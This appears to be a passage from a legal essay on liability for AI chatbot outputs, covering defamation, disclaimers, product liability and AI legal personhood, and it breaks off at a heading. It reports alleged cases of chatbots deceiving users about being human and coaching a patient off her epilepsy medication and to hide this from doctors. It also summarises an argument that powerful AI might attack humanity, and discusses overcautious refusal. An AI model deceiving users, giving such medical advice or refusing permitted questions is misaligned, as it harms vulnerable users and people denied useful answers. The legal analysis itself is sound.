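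If he did warn Google, that matters. In *Walters*, OpenAI could say that it hadn't known what ChatGPT would produce about one radio host. A company that keeps producing an accusation after someone has shown it to be false is much easier to call careless. But he would still need to show that people read the accusation, and only the company may have the records. If 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a man and 1 in 200 gets an answer that calls him a criminal, 50 people have read the accusation, but he may never hear from any of them.

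Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a clearer claim of harm than Walters did. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI-generated summary at the top of search results, which falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claims that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove that, Google can't use the argument that defeated Walters, which was that only one person read the false statement about him and that it caused him no loss.

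### Can a disclaimer take back an assurance?

In *Hedley Byrne*, the bank escaped liability because it had given its reference "without responsibility". The House of Lords reasoned that the bank couldn't have taken on a responsibility it had openly refused. This fits the assurance view well, since someone who disclaims responsibility for a statement hasn't given their word that it's true.

But the bank was answering another bank, which was asking on behalf of a business that could judge what such a reference was worth. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a woman buying a modest house relied on a report, which carried a disclaimer, by her mortgage lender's surveyor. He missed unsupported brickwork in the chimney, which later fell through the roof. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable and didn't protect him. He knew that buyers like her would probably rely on his report,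 that she was in effect paying for it, and that she could hardly afford a second survey.

The pharmacy's customer is more like the house buyer. The pharmacy invites her to ask about medicines because it expects her to believe the answers, and the chatbot would be useless to both of them if she didn't. English statute also prevents a business from using a notice to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. A disclaimer under the answer can't cancel the pharmacy's duty to take care, though it may affect whether she was sensible to rely on the answer.

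Much depends on what the notice says. "This chatbot can make mistakes" doesn't help her decide whether to take the tablets, because it would be true whether the chatbot was wrong once in 100,000 answers or once in five. "This chatbot can't tell you whether medicines are safe together. Ask the pharmacist" does help, and the chatbot would be consistent with that notice if it refused to answer such questions. If it replied "Yes, you can take both" directly above the notice, she would have two conflicting messages from the same pharmacy, and the yes would be the more specific one.

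Counsel raises a similar question about whether a company's express warnings settle what it owes users if it also markets the product as an intelligent assistant. The warnings alone shouldn't settle it. The Taskforce looks at how a business presents its chatbot as a whole, and the business usually controls the tone of the answers as well as the small print. A business that could make its chatbot say "I'm not sure" when the model's answers are unreliable, but prefers a confident tone because customers like it, is responsible for the resulting impression.

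A prominent disclaimer is fairer for general-purpose chatbots, because the developer can't know every subject people will ask about and can reasonably tell users to check anything important. Even then, the disclaimer applies only between the developer and the user. A man whom the chatbot falsely calls a thief never agreed to it, so it can help the developer against him only if it leads readers to doubt the accusation. This is why Enyo Law treats warnings as part of the context in which a court decides what the words meant and how much harm they did.

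### A duty to limit careless speech

Many false answers do too little damage for anyone to sue, as when a student cites a source the chatbot invented or a reader gets a slightly wrong account of a battle. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024) that such errors add up. They use the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual mistakes, misleading references or biased information. They fear that careless speech will gradually degrade what people know and make it more uniform, harming science, education and democratic debate.

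"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties to tell the truth in European law, which apply to particular sectors. One of the measures it examines, a proposed directive on AI liability, has since been withdrawn, as Mishcon de Reya notes. The paper proposes a new legal duty on companies that provide language models to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. It compares this duty with those that already apply in science, education, archives and libraries.

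In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Google's autocomplete had suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed in a businessman's name. The court held that Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but had to act once it knew that one was unlawful. It treated the suggestions as Google's own content, even though nobody at Google had written them.

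The proposal would hold providers to what Bernard Williams called Accuracy, the disposition to take care to get things right. It applies whether or not a model has beliefs, so it avoids the problem that makes deceit so hard to prove. It would also cover a developer whose general-purpose chatbot gives a wrong answer that doesn't count as anyone's statement.

One objection is based on freedom of expression. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to claim falsely to have received a military medal. Several justices feared that a government able to punish statements merely for being false could do so on almost any subject. Wachter and her colleagues could reply that the duty they propose applies to companies and their products, and leaves everyone else free to say what they like. But people increasingly get their information from these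 products, so whoever supervises the products' accuracy has some control over what people read.

The worry has some basis in China. The rules that the Hangzhou court applied already require providers to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable, but they also require output to reflect "core socialist values". The court held that providers have stricter duties over illegal content than over inaccurate content. A duty of accuracy needn't lead to political control, but the people who enforce it would have to be independent of the government.

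A badly designed duty could also make chatbots too cautious. Suppose a provider expects to lose 100 units in penalties for a false answer and 1 unit in annoyed customers for a refusal. It will have its chatbot refuse whenever the chance of being wrong is above 1%. A student with an obscure question about medieval trade would then get no answer, even though one that was 97% likely to be right, with a note of the uncertainty, would have served her well.

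What counts as true is also sometimes unclear. Pharmacists can look up whether a painkiller is dangerous with a blood thinner, but no reference work settles what caused the First World War, and scientists sometimes find that an accepted answer was wrong. Democratic processes can't settle such things by vote, because a majority can be mistaken about history or medicine. They are better suited to choosing which kinds of source a model should rely on and how it should present disagreements between experts.

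The duty is most workable if it concerns what providers do rather than whether each sentence is true. A regulator could require them to measure how often their models are wrong on particular subjects, publish the results, correct errors that people report, and make the models sound less certain where they are less reliable. A provider could meet the duty and still produce some false answers, but the published error rates would help a customer who sued over one to show what the provider knew.

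## Who is liable when a chatbot's advice causes injury or loss?

In 1988, two American mushroom enthusiasts looked up wild mushrooms in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, cooked and ate them, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book was misleading about the most deadly species, but lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) held for a federal appeals court that the information in a book isn't a product, so strict liability for defective products doesn't apply to it. He also held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate.

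The pharmacy's customer also swallowed something dangerous because of what she had read. She can argue that someone made or ran the chatbot carelessly, or that it was defective, and neither argument needs to depend on whose statement the "yes" was. Her chances depend partly on whether a court thinks the chatbot is more like the mushroom guide or the device with the green light.

### Carelessness and defects

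To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking too little care, and that the breach caused her injury. A duty is usually easier to establish for physical injury than for lost money. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had found a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought her. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to people who use its product, even if they have no contract with it. The customer has no contract with the model's developer either.

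The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to omit a precaution if it would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 20 dangerous answers a year, and one in ten leads to an injury that costs 100,000. The expected harm each year is

$$20 \times 0.1 \times 100{,}000 = 200{,}000.$$

If it would cost 30,000 a year to send all such questions to a pharmacist, the pharmacy is careless not to do so. If it would cost 300,000, omitting this precaution isn't careless by Hand's test, and the two people injured in an average year have to bear their own losses. (Courts rarely have such neat figures.)

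Under strict liability, the company pays for those two injuries however careful it was. Paying 200,000 is still cheaper than spending 300,000 on prevention, so the number of injuries may stay the same, but the injured people get compensation.

Even under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. A product can be defective because one copy was made incorrectly, because the design is unsafe, or because it lacks a warning. All the pharmacy's customers use the same model, so complaints about chatbots usually concern design or warnings. American courts commonly ask whether a design is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, rely on consumers' expectations in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies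 Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The safer-design test is much like Hand's test for negligence, so strict liability for a design is often close to liability for negligence.

### A book or a compass?

The mushroom hunters' best argument was that courts had already treated aeronautical charts, which also consist of information, as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. A compass can injure someone by malfunctioning and leading them over a cliff, as well as by exploding in their hand. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another example.

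On this comparison, a pharmacy's chatbot for checking medicines is fairly close to a compass, because the customer gives it some facts about herself and it is meant to return the right result. A chatbot explaining the causes of a war is closer to a book. The same model can do both, so it may make more sense to classify uses than software.

Putnam also had a better excuse than either company behind the chatbot, because it had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. The developer built the system that produced the answer, and the pharmacy gave that system its instructions. Sneed accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check. He cited an earlier case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* was liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and awarded it the magazine's seal of approval. A pharmacy that advertises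 its chatbot as a reliable source of advice about medicines is in a similar position.

Sneed's main concern was that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. He refused to make an exception for instruction books because he saw no clear line between "How To Exercise Properly" and "How To Live A Good Life". A developer whose chatbot answers questions about almost anything could make the same argument, but the pharmacy can't, because it drew a line itself by inviting questions about medicines.

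### The case against Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took an intermediate position. Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became deeply attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, and the defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling shows which claims the law might allow but doesn't establish what happened.

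Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products, but that an app can be a product when the complaint is about how it works. Garcia complained that Character.AI didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters to imitate people, down to hesitations like "Uhm". Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these rather than from the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

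She also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. Garcia could also proceed against Google, which she alleged had learned of the technology's dangers from its own research and had supplied computing services the app needed. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but allowed a claim that characters had deceived users by insisting they were real people. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

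Conway's distinction is hard to apply to the pharmacy's customer. "Yes, you can take both" is information, and it injured her because it was false. But she could also describe the fault as bad design. The chatbot didn't ask what else she was taking, the developer hadn't trained it to stop when it was unsure, and the pharmacy's instruction to keep answers short removed a warning. A book's text is easy to separate from its paper and binding, but a chatbot's design produces its text, so people can rephrase almost any complaint about its answers as a complaint about how it works. Courts could more usefully ask what the company offered the system for, and whether it was reasonably safe for that purpose.

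### Section 230 and free speech

American companies have two further defences that don't depend on how careful they were. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In a case about social media and young people, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) describes this as immunity for "speaking or publishing third-party content". Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply to ChatGPT "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output".

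Calo seems to be right, since no third party wrote the answers. The pharmacy might argue instead that another company's model wrote them. But under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for developing content counts as a provider of it. The pharmacy told the model what to promote and how long its answers should be, so this argument would probably fail if those instructions contributed to the mistake.

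The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive its chatbots' speech. According to MTSU, the developers' lawyers warned that denying chatbots this protection could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises her for leaving open the possibility that they aren't.

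Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the company may be liable for it. A pharmacist's advice is speech, and a customer can sue him if it is careless. In the mushroom case, Sneed excluded strict liability for ideas but accepted that negligence and misrepresentation law can apply to them. The First Amendment is more useful as a defense against claims that would impose liability for accurate information.

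OpenAI makes a similar argument in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The company says that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the claimants amended their suits, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). So the settlement in Garcia's case has only postponed the dispute about whether a chatbot is a product.

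### Bowen Wan's medication

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, developed epilepsy at 14 and took the drug lamotrigine to prevent seizures. She died in February 2026. On 27 October, her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, drew up a schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days, and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) lists their claims as negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence.

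There is some evidence besides the parents' account. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026), *The New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. But these facts don't establish that OpenAI is liable. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT. No court had ruled on the claims by late October, and the law firm Robinson & Cole's note *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk* still described them as unproven in November.

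IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents make the unusual argument that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for medication.

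This is a good way to show that a safer design was feasible, but the comparison isn't perfect. Refusing to reproduce a novel rarely endangers anyone, whereas a model that refuses to discuss prescriptions at all couldn't tell someone with epilepsy that stopping her drug without a doctor's help might kill her. A narrower rule would avoid this problem. It could forbid the model to write a schedule for stopping a prescribed drug and require it to tell her to contact her doctor.

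Causation may be harder to prove. Wan began thinking about changing her medication after Amazon told her she would lose her job, because she worried the drug affected her speech and would hurt her in interviews. OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped taking the drug anyway. Her parents could reply that someone who raised doubts 158 times might well have listened to a different answer. They would also need to show that stopping the drug caused her death, since people with epilepsy can die suddenly even while taking their medication.

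California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that ChatGPT caused the harm autonomously. The same rule applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault. Matthias's argument about machines that learn would therefore fail as a defence on its own, but a company could still use part of it to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

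Wan's case is one of a group of product liability claims against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported coordination and two claimants opposed it. Coordination lets one court manage similar cases together and does not indicate who is right.

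Another suit is even closer to the pharmacy case. CBS News reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. OpenAI again responded that the version he used is no longer available. Withdrawing a model may protect other people, but it isn't a defence to a claim about someone the model has already harmed.

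Bad advice can also cause harm by delaying treatment. A Florida pastor told ChatGPT about his dizzy spells, and it allegedly told him they were "not something dangerous". Small (2026) reports in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* that he later went to hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs.

### The insurer and the unlicensed lawyer

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI over lost money, though the insurer had never used the chatbot itself. It had settled a disability claim with a woman who later wanted to reopen it, and it alleges that ChatGPT helped her breach the settlement. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer says she filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, then used it to bring a new lawsuit.

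The insurer claims that OpenAI interfered with its contract, abused the legal process and practised law without a licence. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the insurer is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

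Saying that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer doesn't help OpenAI much, because the rules against practising law without a licence apply to people who aren't lawyers. Its better argument is that producing a draft for someone isn't practising law, just as selling a book of sample legal letters isn't. That argument weakens as the draft fits one person's case more closely.

The insurer alleges that ChatGPT "was aware" of the settlement, but interfering with a contract generally requires intention, and the insurer would have to show that a person at OpenAI had it, as a claimant in deceit would. Licensing rules also exist mainly to protect people from bad advice, and the insurer was the opponent of the woman who received it. She herself decided what to file, and a court can already penalise people who file baseless motions, which seems a more direct remedy.

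According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The text of the bill, S7263, also covers chatbots that don't claim to be professionals but give substantive advice that only a licensed person may give. If it became law in that form, the pharmacy's customer might have a claim without proving that anyone was careless. But a company could respond by making its chatbot refuse ordinary questions about medicines or tenancy agreements.

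### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts can consider how the product is likely to be used and whether it continues to learn.

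The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to her injury, she may only have to show that it is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. This would help the customer, who has neither the developer's test results nor the expertise to interpret them.

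She may also be able to claim against the pharmacy, because a company that puts its own name on a product can count as its manufacturer. But she can claim only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. A traveller who, like Jake Moffatt, had lost only money would get nothing under the directive.

EU product liability law also treats a book differently from a compass. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The revised directive likewise states that information, such as the content of e-books, isn't a product.

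A developer could therefore argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong, but this isn't convincing for a chatbot meant to answer questions about medicines. The newspaper only published what a columnist had written, whereas the chatbot computes its answer, so a wrong answer is a failure of the software. Courts have not yet decided this.

Each country's own law still governs claims that depend on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

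### English law and pure software

In England, strict liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as "goods or electricity". The Act covers software inside a physical product, but it is doubtful whether it covers software on its own. So the customer could rely on the Act if the device with the green light injured her, but she might not be able to if the pharmacy had put the same program on its website. It is hard to see why her rights should depend on that. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, began a review of product liability in 2025.

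Without strict liability, the customer has to prove negligence, and causation can be difficult even if the pharmacy was plainly careless. Suppose it should have tested the chatbot on 500 questions about blood thinners but tested it on none. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 such questions, the missing tests would almost certainly have revealed the fault. But if the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that they would have done so is only

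$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

An English court normally decides what would have happened on the balance of probabilities, meaning what is more likely than not. On these figures, the tests would probably have found nothing, so her claim could fail unless the pharmacy was careless in some other way. The Taskforce's suggestion that courts can draw inferences from missing records might help her. Under strict liability, she wouldn't need to prove what the tests would have found.

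She also has to show that the painkiller caused the bleeding, since people on blood thinners sometimes bleed without taking one. Suppose 2 in 1,000 bleed anyway and 6 in 1,000 bleed if they take this painkiller. Then the painkiller is responsible for four of every six cases among those who take it, so there is a 67% chance that it caused hers. If only 3 in 1,000 bleed when they take it, the chance is 33%, and she would lose on statistics alone. Courts use such figures cautiously, because her doctors may know more about her case than the statistics show.

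### Dividing a loss of 100,000

Suppose the customer proves that both companies' negligence contributed to her injury and that her loss is 100,000. Suppose also that the chatbot's page clearly advised people on blood thinners to ask a pharmacist, and she ignored this advice. An English court can reduce her compensation for this under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. If the court puts her share of responsibility at 20%, she recovers 80,000.

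The court then divides the 80,000 between the companies. Suppose it assigns 70% to the pharmacy, which switched off a second warning that would have appeared with the answer, and 30% to the developer, which had not tested the model properly on blood thinners:

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customer bears | 20% of 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Pharmacy pays | 70% of 80,000 | 56,000 |
| Developer pays | 30% of 80,000 | 24,000 |

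These shares reflect one judge's view of fault and causation, and another judge might have chosen 60:40. In some places the customer's share can matter even more. In Florida, for example, most negligence claimants who are more than half to blame for their own injuries recover nothing.

In England, the customer can recover all 80,000 from the pharmacy, which can then claim 24,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the pharmacy bears the whole 80,000. Some American states instead make each defendant pay only its own share, so if the developer couldn't pay, the customer would receive 56,000.

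The contract between the two companies can change who finally pays. Here are the results if she recovers the full 80,000 from the pharmacy:

| What the contract provides | Pharmacy's final cost | Developer's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about liability | 56,000 | 24,000 |
| The developer owes the pharmacy at most 10,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| The pharmacy bears all claims | 80,000 | 0 |
| The developer bears all claims | 0 | 80,000 |

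The customer gets 80,000 in every case, because she isn't a party to the contract and it can't reduce what either company owes her. The limit of 10,000 protects the developer only against the pharmacy. If she sued the developer directly, it would have to pay her the 80,000 and could recover only 56,000 from the pharmacy.

A contract like this can be sensible if it puts the cost on the company that can best prevent the harm or insure against it. But a small pharmacy may have to accept a large developer's standard terms, and so pay for a fault it could not have found. English law gives the pharmacy some protection, because a business that uses its standard terms to limit its liability for negligence generally has to show that the limit is reasonable. Without that protection, the developer may have too little financial reason to fix its model, even if it deserves most of the blame.

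### Would wide liability keep useful information from people?

The strongest reason to limit liability is Sneed's worry that it could deprive people of useful information. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Many of them presumably get useful answers, and some may have no doctor to ask. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman thinks claimants' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

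Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about medicines, each worth 1 to the person who asked. Two answers cause injuries that cost 100,000 each. The answers are worth 1,000,000 and the injuries cost 200,000, so people are better off by 800,000 overall. But if the developer earns 0.05 per answer, its income is 50,000. If it had to pay for both injuries, it would lose money and would probably stop answering such questions, even though the answers do far more good than harm.

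Without liability, however, two people each lose 100,000 so that a million others can have cheap answers. Full compensation would add only 0.20 to the cost of each answer, and people who value an answer at 1 should be willing to pay that. In the mushroom case, Sneed said the usual reason for strict product liability is that the businesses selling the products are in the best position to bear the costs and spread them. He declined to extend strict liability to books because he thought losing ideas was worse than losing products.

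Liability could still drive out useful answers if people are used to getting them free, or if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to insure it. Like penalties for false answers, lawsuits could make chatbots too cautious, because someone who gets no answer and doesn't realise that she needs a doctor probably won't sue, even if she is seriously harmed.

But liability also gives companies a reason to find faults that their customers can't see. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), from Garcia's lawyers, emphasises that the alleged harms were foreseeable and that the defendants had a duty to prevent them. Governments can also act without waiting for an injured person to prove a case. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026),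 the attorneys general allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

Liability is most likely to suppress information when the information is accurate and general. Making a developer pay whenever someone misuses a fact would be like making Putnam pay because a poisoner used its encyclopedia to choose a mushroom. The risk is much smaller when a company invites people to describe their medicines and gives each of them an individual answer. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest against the pharmacy and any developer that sells a model for this purpose. They know which questions to test and can include the cost of injuries in their prices, and customers can still ask the pharmacist if the chatbot proves too expensive to insure.

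For a general-purpose chatbot, negligence seems the better rule, as long as claimants can see the developer's test results and a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't excuse the developer. The developer can't test every subject, but it can find out which ones people often ask about and where a wrong answer could kill them. For example, if a user says she wants to stop taking her epilepsy drug, that is enough information for the chatbot to send her to a doctor.

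## Should an AI system itself be able to bear liability?

The customer can't recover anything from the chatbot because the law doesn't treat it as something that can own or owe money. A legislature could change this. A company isn't human either, but it can own a building, borrow money, sue a supplier and lose a case in its own name. Lawyers call this capacity legal personality.

The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ from one kind of legal person to another. A company can make contracts, for example, but it can't marry. India has given a form of legal personality to temples, and New Zealand to a river. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that, on the dominant theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. A legislature could therefore make the chatbot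 a legal person without first finding out whether it thinks. Whether it should depends largely on what that would achieve for people like the customer.

### Replacing a pharmacist with a chatbot

If a pharmacist carelessly gives a customer dangerous advice at work, English law normally makes the employer pay, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the pharmacist well. This is called vicarious liability. No one can be vicariously liable for a chatbot, however. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons, as Mishcon de Reya reports, that one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong for which another legal person is liable, and an AI system isn't a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, as Slaughter and May notes. The decisions in *Moffatt* and the Hangzhou case also start from the position that an AI system isn't a legal person.

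Suppose a pharmacy's staff carelessly give five dangerous answers a year, each costs a customer 20,000, and the pharmacy has to pay the 100,000. It then replaces the staff with a chatbot that it has tested properly but that makes the same five mistakes. Since no person was careless, the pharmacy may owe nothing in negligence. It would then save 100,000 a year in damages without making its customers any safer, and the five who were harmed would bear the loss themselves.

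Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, expect a gap of this kind to emerge as AI systems replace employees. They think the law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that carries the same risk as the old one, and they propose a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI. This would close the gap without making the chatbot a legal person.

English law already closes this gap in some places. A hospital has a duty to treat its patients safely that it can't pass on. The Taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable if an AI system caused the harm the hospital had to guard against, even if the hospital wasn't negligent in using the system. It is less clear that a pharmacy owes such a duty to someone who asks a question on its website.

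### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament made a non-binding request that the European Commission consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A group of experts replied in an open letter that giving robots legal personality would be ethically and legally inappropriate. The Law Commission notes that nothing further came of the request.

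The Law Commission again raised the "perhaps radical" option of granting AI systems legal personality in 2025, though it wasn't sure any existing system was advanced enough. It listed three possible benefits. Legal personality could fill gaps where no human or company seems to be liable, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and give the systems themselves a reason to be safe. The second benefit should worry customers, because any loss the developer no longer bears falls on someone else.

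Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a different reason for change. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people and future AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Attacking always gets a side 1 more than keeping the peace, so both attack and end up with 1.

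Now suppose trade would be worth another 5 to each side over the years. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner is then worth 8 and attacking it is still worth 4, so a side would attack only if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, because nobody can trade for long if they can't enforce a bargain or keep what they earn. They point out in Lawfare that companies and states already have these rights.

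Salib and Goldstein's argument has little bearing on the pharmacy's chatbot, which, as far as anyone has shown, has no plans that the pharmacy might interfere with. But they also hold that AI systems must have these rights before the law can impose duties on them directly. That point applies to any system expected to pay compensation, since an order to pay 100,000 is useless against something that can't own anything.

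### Suing a chatbot

The customer would first need to know what she was suing. The same model may answer questions for hundreds of businesses, and a single business may run many copies of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes registering "A-corps", legal identities much like companies. Whatever an AI system does under an A-corp's identity would count as the A-corp's action, so the A-corp couldn't avoid liability by claiming that one of its systems had exceeded its authority. The customer would sue the A-corp named on the pharmacy's page, without having to work out which copy had answered her.

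*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that an AI system that people could sue would also need assets in its own name that a court could seize. The pharmacy or the developer might have to pay a fixed sum into an account before launch, or buy insurance. The Law Commission suggests that the owners might also have to register, just as English companies must disclose their directors and the people who control them, and file annual accounts.

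The court would then have to decide whether the chatbot had been careless. The obvious comparison is with a reasonable pharmacist, but the Law Commission doubts that this standard suits a system that may be better than a human professional at some things and worse at others. For example, the chatbot may recognise more drug interactions than any pharmacist but often fail to ask what else a customer is taking. In this customer's case, the pharmacist's standard seems fair, because the pharmacy offered her the chatbot's advice instead of a pharmacist's. If she won, the court would order payment from the account.

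### An accountable but empty person

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 against making AI systems legal persons. They accepted that legislatures could do it, but thought people would use such systems to shield themselves from liability, for example by having a robot run a risky business and take on its debts.

Bryson and her colleagues compared this with the International Tin Council, which a group of governments set up to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the governments, but the House of Lords held that the creditors' contracts were with the Council alone. Courts can sometimes look behind an artificial person and make the people who control it pay, but they rarely do. Bryson and her colleagues also pointed out that there might be nobody behind a robot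 that had run without human direction for years.

Punishing the chatbot wouldn't help much either. It would have no other use for the money it lost to a fine. Fining a company affects people, because its shareholders lose money and its directors may lose their jobs. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. The law could find, question, prosecute and replace these people. She concludes that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling AI agents.

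The Law Commission's third benefit, that liability might make the systems themselves behave better, has some plausibility, since a developer could train a chatbot to avoid answers that lead to payouts. But the improvement would come from the training, and making the developer pay would give the developer the same reason to do it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests a more direct incentive. Anthropic has made donations to a charity of Claude's "choosing", and if Claude could hold assets itself, the promise of them might encourage good behaviour more reliably. This would work only if Claude had stable preferences about the money. The paper accepts that legal personality isn't necessary to close responsibility gaps in tort law, but says that it could sometimes help.

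### Laws against AI personhood

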